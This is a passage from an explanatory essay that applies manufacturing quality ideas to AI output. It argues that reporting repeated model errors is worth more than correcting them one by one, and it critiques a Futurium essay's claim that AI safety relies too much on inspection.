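One mistake can also appear in thousands of outputs. Suppose a vaccination guideline changes and the model gives the old advice in 300 drafts. Few doctors know about the change, so they catch this error 20% of the time. If each doctor corrects only the draft in front of her, about 240 wrong replies go out. But if the first doctor to notice the error reports it and the hospital stops these drafts at once, four wrong replies will have gone out on average, since (1 − 0.2) ÷ 0.2 = 4. The hospital can then search for those replies and write to the patients.

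When errors repeat, reporting them is therefore far more valuable than only correcting them. Hunter recommends using inspection this way, and it works even when reviewers miss most errors. But it requires a quick way to report a problem and someone with the authority to stop the drafts.

### Is AI safety repeating the inspection mistake?

*You Cannot Inspect Safety Into a System*, an essay on the European Commission's Futurium website, argues that AI developers rely on inspection, the mistake Deming warned manufacturers about. It counts testing models for bad behaviour, filtering outputs and training with human feedback as inspection. It argues that inspection can't keep up because developers release models to huge numbers of users within months, users ask things nobody tested, and even the developers can't see what produces a bad output.

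The argument that checking can't keep up with the volume of AI output is right for human reviewers. At the software company that doubled its code changes per developer, the number of changes grew much faster than the number of reviewers. The argument is less convincing for automatic checks, since software can look up a million citations almost as easily as a thousand.

The essay also classifies too many practices as inspection. Training with human feedback changes the model and therefore its later outputs, which is closer to improving a factory's materials than to sorting its finished products. Testing a model before release resembles the FDA's requirement to validate a process before selling its products. The essay's criticism would better fit a developer that tested a model, found a fault and only added a filter.

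As an alternative, the essay proposes ATLAS, a technology its author's team is developing. ATLAS would act on a model's internal state to prevent errors from forming, but the essay gives no measurements of how well it works. In a comment posted in April 2026, Remy Wehrung objects that mature high-stakes industries combine safe design with monitoring and later oversight. Drug regulation supports his point, because FDA requires both validated processes and continued checks. To show that ATLAS could replace some of the later checks on AI outputs, its developers would have to compare error rates with and without it on cases they had not used to build it.
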